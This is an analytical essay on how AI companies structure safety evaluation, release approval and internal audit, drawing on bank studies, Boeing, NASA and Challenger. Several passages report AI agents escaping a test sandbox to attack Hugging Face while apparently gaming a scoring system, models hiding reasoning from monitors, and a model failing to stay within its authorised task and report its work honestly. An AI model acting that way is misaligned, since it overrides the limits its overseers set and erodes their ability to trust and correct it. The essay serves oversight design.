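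OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the chief executive broad formal powers over safety work. It defines "OpenAI Leadership" as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group, provides the resources for carrying out the framework, and makes the final deployment decision, with or without the group's participation. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so these rules may have changed.

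### A board committee, and the evidence from banks

The best statistical evidence on reporting to the board comes from banks. A bank's chief risk officer estimates how much the bank could lose and challenges the managers who want to lend or trade more, which is close to what a head of safety evaluation does.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined whether American banks performed better in the crisis of 2007 and 2008 if their chief risk officer reported directly to the board rather than to the chief executive or someone else. It used regressions to compare the banks' share returns and return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital), allowing for differences such as board size and the chief executive's shareholding. Banks whose risk officers reported to the board did significantly better on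 both measures, which in that period meant they lost less.

By contrast, most ordinary measures of good governance, including board independence, had no significant link with performance, and some had a negative one. One possible reason is that a board acting faithfully for shareholders may encourage risks that they like. An AI company that gives its evaluators a reporting line to a board of investors could have the same problem.

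Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength of risk management at just over 70 of the largest listed US bank holding companies. The index combines factors such as whether a bank's chief risk officer is a senior executive and among its five best-paid people, how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee is. Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and lower tail risk (the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days) during it. Between 1995 and 2010, banks with a higher index in one year also tended to have lower tail risk and higher profits in the next.

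This index mostly measures rank, pay and how active the committee is, so it is better evidence for giving risk officers high standing than for any particular reporting line. It offers little support for moving the head of evaluation under the board while paying her far less than the head of research.

Both studies are open to the objection that careful banks may simply choose stronger risk officers. In an invented example, 50 of 100 banks are cautious. In a crash, every cautious bank loses 20% of its value and every other bank loses 50%, whoever the risk officer reports to. If 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the others have a risk officer who reports to the board, those 50 banks lose 26% on average and the remaining 50 lose 44%. A researcher would find a gap of 18 percentage points even though the reporting line had no effect.

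Aebi and colleagues compared different banks in a single crisis, so they could adjust for the differences they measured but not for caution itself. Ellul and Yerramilli had many years of data and could compare each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of differences in caution that stay constant. They also allowed for the possibility that a bank's past losses had led it to strengthen its controls. Some doubt remains, because a new chief executive who dislikes risk might promote the risk officer and sell the riskiest assets in the same year, and some of the benefit of the sale would then appear to come from the promotion.

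The two studies make it likely that strong risk officers help, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from reporting to the board. Applying the result to AI companies adds more uncertainty, because banks measure most of their risks in money and have long records of past losses, whereas an AI evaluator may have to argue for delaying a release to avoid a kind of accident that has never happened. Both studies also judge success partly by returns to shareholders, who don't bear most of the harm if a model helps somebody attack a power grid.

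An independent board committee can also know too little. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, oversees safety across the company. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These members should be able to follow a technical dispute, but the 2025 framework lets the committee require reports from "OpenAI Leadership" and gives the evaluators no direct reporting line to it. The evaluators' findings therefore reach the directors through the chief executive or a designate.

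If evaluators reported to the committee, directors could appoint the head of evaluation, set her pay and budget, meet her without management and hear appeals, while leaving her to run the department day to day. The greater danger is that evaluators become isolated, because researchers may come to see them as inspectors and tell them less. The board would therefore also have to guarantee them access to models, logs and meetings.

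### A double line to management and the board

Under rules that the US Federal Reserve adopted in 2014, the chief risk officer of a large bank must report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The officer needs the chief executive's help to get things done, and the committee needs a source of information that the chief executive cannot cut off.

The rule has little effect if the post is empty. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, while rising interest rates were cutting the value of its bonds, and it collapsed in March 2023. Two reporting lines also mean two superiors, and the structure is incomplete until the company decides which of them controls pay and removal. Boeing and NASA settled this differently.

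### Boeing's employees who certified aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated part of its certification work to employees of aircraft manufacturers, because it has too few engineers to check every component itself. Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at a company, and they dealt directly with FAA specialists. In 2009 it gave Boeing an Organization Designation Authorization, which let Boeing select and manage these employees. They were supposed to represent the FAA when they approved a design, but Boeing paid and promoted them.

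Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. In September 2020, the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee published the findings of their investigation, which described a 2016 survey by Boeing of its employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The investigators also found that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, which he considered catastrophic, and that Boeing had not told the FAA.

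The survey measures perceptions, and nobody knows how the MAX would have fared under the older system. Boeing also withheld information from the FAA in other ways, so pressure on the certifying employees was at most one of several causes. But the survey does show that many people with a formal duty to a regulator felt influenced by the company that paid them.

Later reforms left part of this problem in place. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people manufacturers select and made it illegal to interfere with them. Boeing also moved those it selected under separate management. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that this move had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and layoff rankings.

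A head of evaluation who has only a dotted line to the board is in roughly the position of Boeing's certifying employees.

### The technical authority NASA created after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing the seven people aboard. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for images that might have shown the damage, but managers did not obtain them.

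The Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked beyond that decision to the structure of the organisation. The shuttle programme controlled its own budget and schedule, and could also waive its own technical requirements. Its safety staff depended on the programme for much of their funding. In August 2003 the investigators recommended an independent technical engineering authority with its own powers. It would:

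- set the technical standards for the shuttle and be the only body able to waive them;
- own the systems for analysing and reporting hazards;
- decide which events counted as anomalies;
- verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch.

NASA headquarters was to fund the authority directly, and the authority was to have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Its power to decide what counted as an anomaly mattered because foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The equivalent at an AI company would be letting the evaluators decide whether a sandbox escape is a safety incident or an ordinary software bug.

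NASA first made its chief engineer the technical authority, and he issued warrants that let engineers approve or refuse changes in their own specialities. From 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, replaced this with a system based in NASA's field centres. Engineers and safety specialists worked alongside each project, but their authority came from a separate chain that ran through the centre's director to the chief engineer or chief safety officer in Washington. The projects did not control the funding for these staff. Someone who disagreed with a project manager could take the dispute up this chain as far as the administrator.

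This gave NASA much of what the investigators had asked for, and it let specialists see problems early. The separation was less complete than originally recommended, since a centre's director also wants the centre's projects to succeed. Both reporting chains also ended with the administrator. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety declined to endorse the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam might again come off the tank. Griffin heard their objections and launched anyway, and the crew returned safely. One safe flight is not enough to tell who had judged the risk better, but both officials opposed the launch on the record and kept their posts.

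NASA and Boeing both put their checkers close to the work, but they differed mainly in how they funded them. NASA paid for its checkers from outside the project, while Boeing's certifying employees depended on Boeing for their salaries.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

The safety teams that OpenAI has closed did different jobs, and only one was mainly responsible for safety evaluation, though press accounts often count them together.

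| Team | Main work | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people | Announced in 2023, dissolved in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AI that matches people at most work | Disbanded in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining and promoting the company's mission | Disbanded in February 2026 after 16 months |
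| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from models | Reportedly disbanded in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power. The team never received it, according to a Fortune report that Obsolete cites. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into its wider research organisation. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Aaron Holmes thought at the time that this might be better than keeping the researchers isolated.

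Many safety researchers left anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of highly advanced AI remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). This count comes from one former employee who had quit as a critic of the company. He also said that some of those who stayed were doing similar work on other teams, so closing a team may not end its research. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and scientific approach to risk.

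*OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, reassigned the members and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. The closure removed a voice from internal debates but probably had little direct effect on how the company tested models.

OpenAI's Preparedness team began in late 2023. Under the first version of the company's Preparedness Framework, the team was to assess catastrophic risks, run safety drills and coordinate with another team on outside audits. In the same document, OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group to bring together expertise from across the company. The Preparedness team did not keep a leader for long. Mądry led it until July 2024, and Quiñonero Candela until spring 2025.

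By then, OpenAI had distributed preparedness work among several teams covering capabilities, evaluations and safety measures, a spokesperson told Obsolete. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group, was in effect running safety governance. OpenAI had no permanent head of Preparedness when it advertised the post in December 2025 at a salary of $550,000 plus equity (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In February 2026 the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. He held the post for about five months, then moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. Agarwal left OpenAI in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*.

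In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the reorganisation was meant to integrate research, safety, security and model development more closely, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

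OpenAI denied the Financial Times's report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW printed the denial in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

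Both accounts describe senior people who are each responsible for one subject, and TNW notes that nobody disputes this arrangement. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. OpenAI's earlier statements don't settle this, because in 2025 the company said it had distributed preparedness work, but a few months later it was recruiting a head of Preparedness.

The reporting lines are clearer than the status of the team. The research leaders report to Jain, Jain to Glaese, and Glaese to Chen. A research leader who objects to a model's cyber capabilities may therefore have to go through safety and research management to reach the chief executive, unless they take the objection to the Safety Advisory Group. Who sets the research leaders' pay and who can move them to other work doesn't depend on whether OpenAI calls them a team.

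### One dedicated team or evaluators spread among others

A single evaluation team can see how different dangers combine. OpenAI's 2025 framework warns that strong cyber capabilities combined with the ability to act for long periods without direction could let a model get past sandboxes and monitoring. The attack on Hugging Face was close to that combination, since the agents had to break out of a test environment and then keep working towards a goal. If a company splits evaluation by subject, the cyber specialists may study the break-in while another group studies the agents' persistence, and somebody has to be responsible for combining their findings.

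One team is also easier to hold to account. TNW argues that regulators, reporters and staff could point to a named team as the one that had judged a model too dangerous. When responsibility is scattered, even employees can lose track of it. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete in 2025 that safety work was so compartmentalised that they could not tell what the company had promised or who was doing it.

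TNW also describes how a separate team can file warnings that nobody acts on, while the people who know the models best write none of the assessments. Engineers may assume that safety is the other team's job. Evaluators who work inside the group that builds a model pick up informal knowledge that would never appear in a report, such as which result surprised the researchers last week. Many companies have moved their computer-security staff into engineering teams for this reason.

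The two designs also differ in how quickly and quietly an executive can dismantle them. One announcement can close a dedicated team, but people notice, as the coverage of Preparedness showed. Closing a scattered function takes longer and attracts less attention, because the executive can reassign one evaluator in March and leave another's post empty in June. Dismissals are harder to hide. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026 was already public a week before they released a letter about it, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

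A company can place evaluators in different teams and still have them all report to one head of evaluation. Large firms often do this with accountants, who work in each division but answer to the finance director, and NASA's technical authorities worked on the same principle. In an AI company, a cyber evaluator could work with the model's developers every day, while a head of evaluation outside research hired her, set her pay and collected her findings. That head would also need a few people to examine combined risks and write one assessment of the whole model. This costs more, and evaluators may still become loyal to the developers they work with, so the head of evaluation would have to rotate them between projects.

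OpenAI's August 2026 statement describes something close to this up to the head of safety, Jain, since the subject leaders all report to her. She in turn reports into the research organisation. Having her report to the chief executive and a board committee instead would change who controls the evaluators without moving any of them away from the researchers.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

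Anthropic gives responsibility for its safety policy to one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer. In October 2024 the post passed from Sam McCandlish to Jared Kaplan, both co-founders. The version of the policy published that month made the officer responsible for carrying it out and making sure the work had enough resources. The officer also approved relevant decisions on training and deployment, received reports of possible breaches from staff, and had to tell the board promptly about any breach that created a material risk of catastrophe.

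Responsibility is much clearer under this arrangement than under OpenAI's. If the evaluations ran short of staff, or a warning about a breach went unanswered, the board would know whom to ask. A co-founder can also speak to the chief executive as a near-equal, and the bank studies suggest that such standing matters.

But Kaplan was also Anthropic's chief science officer, so he had to weigh research progress against safety, as Glaese does at OpenAI in a less senior position. As a co-founder, he was harder to push aside than a hired manager, but he also had more to gain from the company's commercial success. When one post holds so many responsibilities, one person's mistake or absence affects everything from resources to complaints.

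The duty to inform the board gave the officer a partial second reporting line, because the officer could report a serious breach without the chief executive's permission. But the duty covered only breaches of the policy, and an evaluator can have good reason to think a model is dangerous even when the company has followed every rule. The policy also did not give the board sole power to appoint or remove the officer, so directors relied on warnings from someone the chief executive might be able to replace.

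## Deciding on release: who approves, who can stop it and who can overrule

A head of evaluation who reports to the right people can still be overruled on a release. Whether her findings affect the decision depends on what the person deciding must do first, who else has to agree, and who is told if the decision goes against her advice. These internal rules matter a great deal in the United States, where companies choose whether to give the government a model for testing before release and nobody has to publish the results (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

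### A release procedure and the ways round it

A sound procedure has six steps:

1. Before training starts, the company writes down which test results would stop a release and which events require a new review.
2. The evaluators report every test they ran, including repeats and failures.
3. A reviewer recommends in writing whether to release the model, and anyone who disagrees can attach a dissent.
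4. One named person decides, signs the decision and gives reasons.
5. Someone whom that person cannot overrule may veto the release, and the evaluators can appeal to them.
6. If the decision-maker goes against the recommendation, the evaluators send a record of the override to the board.

The criteria in the first step can be specific. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample policy for an imaginary developer, written by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The developer runs light tests whenever the effective computing power used in training doubles, and before it gives the model new tools or lets more teams use it. One version of the draft also sets a threshold for cyberattacks, which a model reaches when it can solve, half the time, problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR does not claim that these measures would make the risks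 acceptable.

An executive who dislikes an evaluation result can change the release criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, which leaves some room for such a change. A dated, public history of the criteria would expose a change made the week before a launch. A less conspicuous way to avoid review is to call a new model a minor update. An auditor can detect this by comparing the list of models in service with the list of evaluation reports, because the new model will have no report.

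The evaluation report can mislead even if every number in it is correct. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes research in which Anthropic warned that a model may refuse a harmful request at first, then comply after several follow-up questions. An executive who allows time only for single-question tests will get a result that makes the model look safer. The evaluators' original list of planned tests would show which ones were skipped.

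An executive can also ask for a failed test to be rerun. Suppose the company requires that a model never escape from its sandbox in 50 test runs, and the model from the earlier example escapes in two of them. If its true chance of escaping is 4% per run, a fresh set of 50 runs will show no escapes about 13% of the time (0.96⁵⁰). With up to five fresh sets, the chance of at least one set with no escapes is about 50%. The evaluation report must therefore list every set, and the company must keep the logs where the executive cannot delete them.

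Pressure on the written recommendation is harder to detect. If an executive tells the reviewers what he wants before they write anything, they may never produce a negative draft. Reviewers can protect themselves by filing their opinion before the first meeting with management, so that any later change is visible.

The fourth step fails if a committee approves the release without recording who voted for it, or if the chief executive gets a subordinate to sign. The evidence of either failure is an approval that has no name on it or names someone who lacked the authority to give it.

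The simplest way to defeat a veto is to leave too little time to use it. A director who receives a long report the night before an announced launch will probably not stop it, and many procedures treat silence as consent. A company could instead keep the model locked until the person with the veto enters an approval. An executive might persuade an engineer to break the lock, but the access logs would record it. The executive might also describe the launch as a small trial, but user records would then show that people had used the model before it was approved.

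Recording overrides does not help if an executive persuades the people who objected to withdraw their objection, because the file will then show that everyone agreed. The only trace may be a recommendation that changed from no to yes without any new evidence.

### The night before the Challenger launch

NASA planned to launch the space shuttle Challenger on the morning of 28 January 1986, after a night of freezing weather. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in its two booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly and let hot gas escape. In a conference call on the evening of 27 January, Thiokol recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest earlier flight.

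Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, disputed the engineers' reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so the contractor had something close to a veto.

Thiokol's managers left the call to talk among themselves for about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said the managers had to make a management decision, and told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and the four managers agreed to recommend a launch without asking the engineers to vote. Another vice president signed the new recommendation and faxed it to NASA. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused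 to sign it. The next day Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, chaired by William Rogers, found that the NASA officials who gave final approval to launch had not heard about the engineers' objections. It thought they would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. Nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the conference call where the engineers objected. The commission also found that NASA had formally prohibited launches in 1985 because of the problem with the rocket joint, then waived that restriction before each later flight.

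Mulloy and Hardy at NASA questioned Thiokol's advice against launching until Thiokol reversed it. Nobody at NASA formally overrode the company, so a rule requiring them to report overrides would have produced no report. Boisjoly later testified that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, although they normally had to show that it was safe. AI evaluators could face the same reversal, and they can seldom prove that a new model will cause a disaster.

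The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed part of this account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managers broke no rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. NASA and Thiokol had seen damaged O-rings on earlier flights and had gradually come to regard the damage as acceptable. If she is right, better override rules alone would not have been enough. But under either explanation, it would have helped if McDonald or Boisjoly could have appealed directly to the officials in charge of the launch.

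### Who has the last word at OpenAI

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, let the board veto the leadership's decisions, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). Under the 2025 version, described in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend approving a model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards, but the leadership still decides. The Safety and Security Committee can also hold back a release. OpenAI said in September 2024 that this committee would become an independent committee of the board. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release.

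OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under the framework, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. When it does deploy one, it records why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. This record is useful because an auditor can later check whether any of those conditions has occurred. However, the SAG and outside experts advise only "as available and appropriate", so the company could write the justification without them.

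### Who has the last word at Anthropic

Anthropic's first safety policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the 2024 version, staff who believed a model was still well below a dangerous threshold wrote a report making that case and sent it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*).

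Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, experts inside the company draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the officer still make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate, and on any plans for development or deployment that follow from it. After deciding, they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

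The board and the trust must approve the report in advance only when the argument for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other developers' models already create. An executive who wanted to avoid their approval could justify the same decision on other grounds. The directors might learn of this from the internal criticism, which they receive with the report. Anthropic also promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, which makes it hard to hide a disagreement.

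The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. It also doesn't require a new Risk Report for each release. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but Anthropic decides what counts as significant.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

These four companies published less about their decisions in their 2025 safety frameworks, and they may have changed their procedures since.

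When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's critical capability levels, the company requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body must find the case adequate before general release. The company names several councils that can do this kind of review, including its AGI Safety Council, but does not say who can overrule them.

At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, receive the test results with a written recommendation and make the final decision. Meta leaves the decision to "a leadership team", which can approve a model or demand more testing or protection. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman and controls most of its shareholder votes, so its directors could not resist him for long.

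xAI sets numerical criteria but no path to a decision. For example, a model must answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information. The company also planned to make a named employee responsible for each type of risk. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, presumably has the last word.

| Company | Last word within management | Who else can stop a release | Undocumented |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designated person | Safety and Security Committee | Whether the committee has ever stopped one |
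| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, when marginal risk is central | What happens if the two executives disagree |
| Google DeepMind | A governance council | Nobody named | Who can overrule the council |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | Nobody named | Whether evaluators can appeal |
| Meta | A leadership team | Nobody named | Who belongs to the team |
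| xAI | Nobody named | Nobody named | The whole path |

A board can normally overrule or dismiss a chief executive even if the safety policy gives it no such role. But directors who have no part in approving releases may learn of a dangerous one only after it has happened.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft Deployment Safety Board

By 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review their most powerful models before release. Former employees and directors have since alleged that, on three occasions, someone bypassed it or misreported its decisions.

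In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 using an unreleased version of GPT-4, without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that Bing had run small trials with an early version of the model. A spokesman said the board had not reviewed the trials beforehand but had approved them later.

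The other two accounts come from the journalist Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) and concern OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In late 2022, Hagey reports, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. Altman also reportedly told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers did not think another model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed the safety board's review. When she checked with Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer, he did not know where Altman had got that impression.

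OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the results of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, and found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary, which did not address these approvals individually.

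The India trials are the best established of the three, because Microsoft confirmed them. The other two accounts depend on the memories and messages of people who had fallen out with Altman or questioned his honesty, and misunderstandings are possible. All three became known because someone outside the normal approval process asked a question or spoke up. Toner could compare Altman's statement with the approval records because she was a director. According to Hagey, OpenAI's directors learned of the India trials from an employee.

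### Why approval must cover training and internal use

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation and published its findings in August. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

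The harm came from safety evaluation itself. The agents were taking a test of their cyber abilities, and OpenAI had not yet released anything to the public. A procedure that begins when a company wants to launch a product would have started too late, even with good criteria and an independent person holding the veto. Before the test began, someone who had not helped design it should have had to approve its containment.

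Other incidents may have had similar causes. California is suing OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He also alleges that OpenAI puts growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these claims.

Unreleased models can also be more capable than those the public can use. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI described some of their internal models as far ahead of the released ones, according to an Axios report summarised in Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. Some of these models had reportedly shown signs of hiding their reasoning from the people who monitor them. Both claims rely on unnamed sources. The British government's AI Security Institute made a related point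 publicly in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), warning that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing their models.

Existing rules cover internal deployment unevenly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to it only "in some cases", when a model might get round its overseers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review before internal deployment, but the company's policy lets it start using a much riskier model internally and publish its analysis up to 30 days after it recognises the risk. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, complains that Anthropic's separate legal compliance framework has no binding rules on internal deployment. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists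 controls on training and internal deployment among the gaps in regulation, along with a power to stop.

### OpenAI's reviews at each stage

After the attack, OpenAI introduced one safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before it can be released to the public. In November 2026 OpenAI said it had restructured its research systems to contain its models, partly by cutting those systems off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape the research environment, and monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools.

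These changes deal with the right problem, but OpenAI has not explained who can refuse to let a model move to the next stage. It says its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. An executive could therefore approve internal use without consulting either body and still follow the published procedure. They could also avoid the review by leaving a model in the research stage while employees use it for ordinary work. This would be visible in the access logs if they recorded who used the model and for what purpose.

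OpenAI also wants a check during research. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still writing the rules.

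Requiring approval for every experiment would slow research, and reviewers who see hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them carefully. METR's sample policy suggests a compromise: quick tests at fixed points during training, and a full assessment when those tests or a planned change reveal a material difference. The company would still need to decide who can stop a run after a worrying test result, because a run that continues over the weekend may cause harm before a committee meets.

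### GPT-6.1 Astra and the releases that management withholds

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release its new GPT-6.1 Astra model to the public. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what work it had done, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. She described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to persist when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

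OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to launch in October, so the decision was probably costly. The decision also followed a specific finding about the model's behaviour. This is good evidence that OpenAI's evaluations can affect a release, at least when its leaders take them seriously.

The decision is much weaker evidence of independence. OpenAI has not said whether Jain, the SAG, the leadership or the SSC made it, or whether anyone opposed it. The chief executive had his own reasons to be careful, since the company was still dealing with the Hugging Face attack and had just disclosed further incidents. If he agreed with Jain, we can learn little from the decision about what would have happened if he had wanted to launch.

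A delay announced by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 30 November 2026 raises the same question. He said the company was holding back to improve safety, but news reports differed on what it was delaying. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, called it a pause in the general release of new advanced models. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the company had moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the first main stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident or specific safety concern had prompted the decision, and that he might extend the delay. Anthropic's recently listed shares rose 8% that day, so whatever caused the rise, investors did not appear to punish him for being cautious.

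An outsider may learn little from a company's voluntary decision to delay a release. Suppose, as an invented example, that she thinks the company's overseers are equally likely to be independent or controlled by its executives. Companies with independent overseers withhold 10% of their models, while those with controlled overseers withhold 8%, because their executives are sometimes cautious anyway. If the company withholds a model, her estimate of the chance that its overseers are independent should rise only from 50% to about 56% (10 ÷ 18).

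Suppose she then learns that the company withheld the model despite the chief executive's written objection. If companies with independent overseers withhold 2% of their models this way, and other companies 0.1%, the chance that this company's overseers are independent rises to about 95%. No AI company has published a record of such a case. For GPT-6.1 Astra, dated records could show whether the evaluators objected before the leadership decided, and whether the leadership can now lift the hold without the evaluators' agreement.

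## Setting up an internal audit unit

Dated records of objections and approvals help only if somebody outside the release process reads them. In most large companies, an internal audit unit does this. Evaluators run the safety tests, and the audit unit checks that the tests, approvals and reports to the board happened as company policy requires.

### The case for a unit, and its limits

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) points out that most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and that executives may tell directors what they want to hear. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the risk estimates it gets from the head of risk, for example by reporting that the method behind them is flawed. Based on public information, none of the leading AI developers appeared to have an internal audit unit when Schuett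 wrote.

He thinks the unit could find weaknesses in safety evaluations that the evaluators miss or play down:

| Why an evaluation may mislead | What an internal auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Nobody tested for a particular capability | Examine how the team chose its tests, and ask what other developers test |
| Laboratory results may not carry over to ordinary use | Try to predict later results from early ones, to see how well the tests generalise |
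| The people who build a model often test it during training | Attend the discussions of results and challenge convenient readings |
| Tests record behaviour but not the reasons for it | Test whether the model can deceive its evaluators |

Auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety policy. The staff who judge whether safeguards are adequate have a strong incentive to say yes, because pausing development is very expensive. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether people treat the policy as a formality. He would also let employees take concerns to the auditors, who are independent of management but can keep dangerous technical details inside the company.

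Schuett accepts that audits can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he estimates that if an audit had found serious flaws in that work, it could have added weeks or months. The unit would also be hard to staff because few people know both auditing and advanced AI. A company would have to train some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing.

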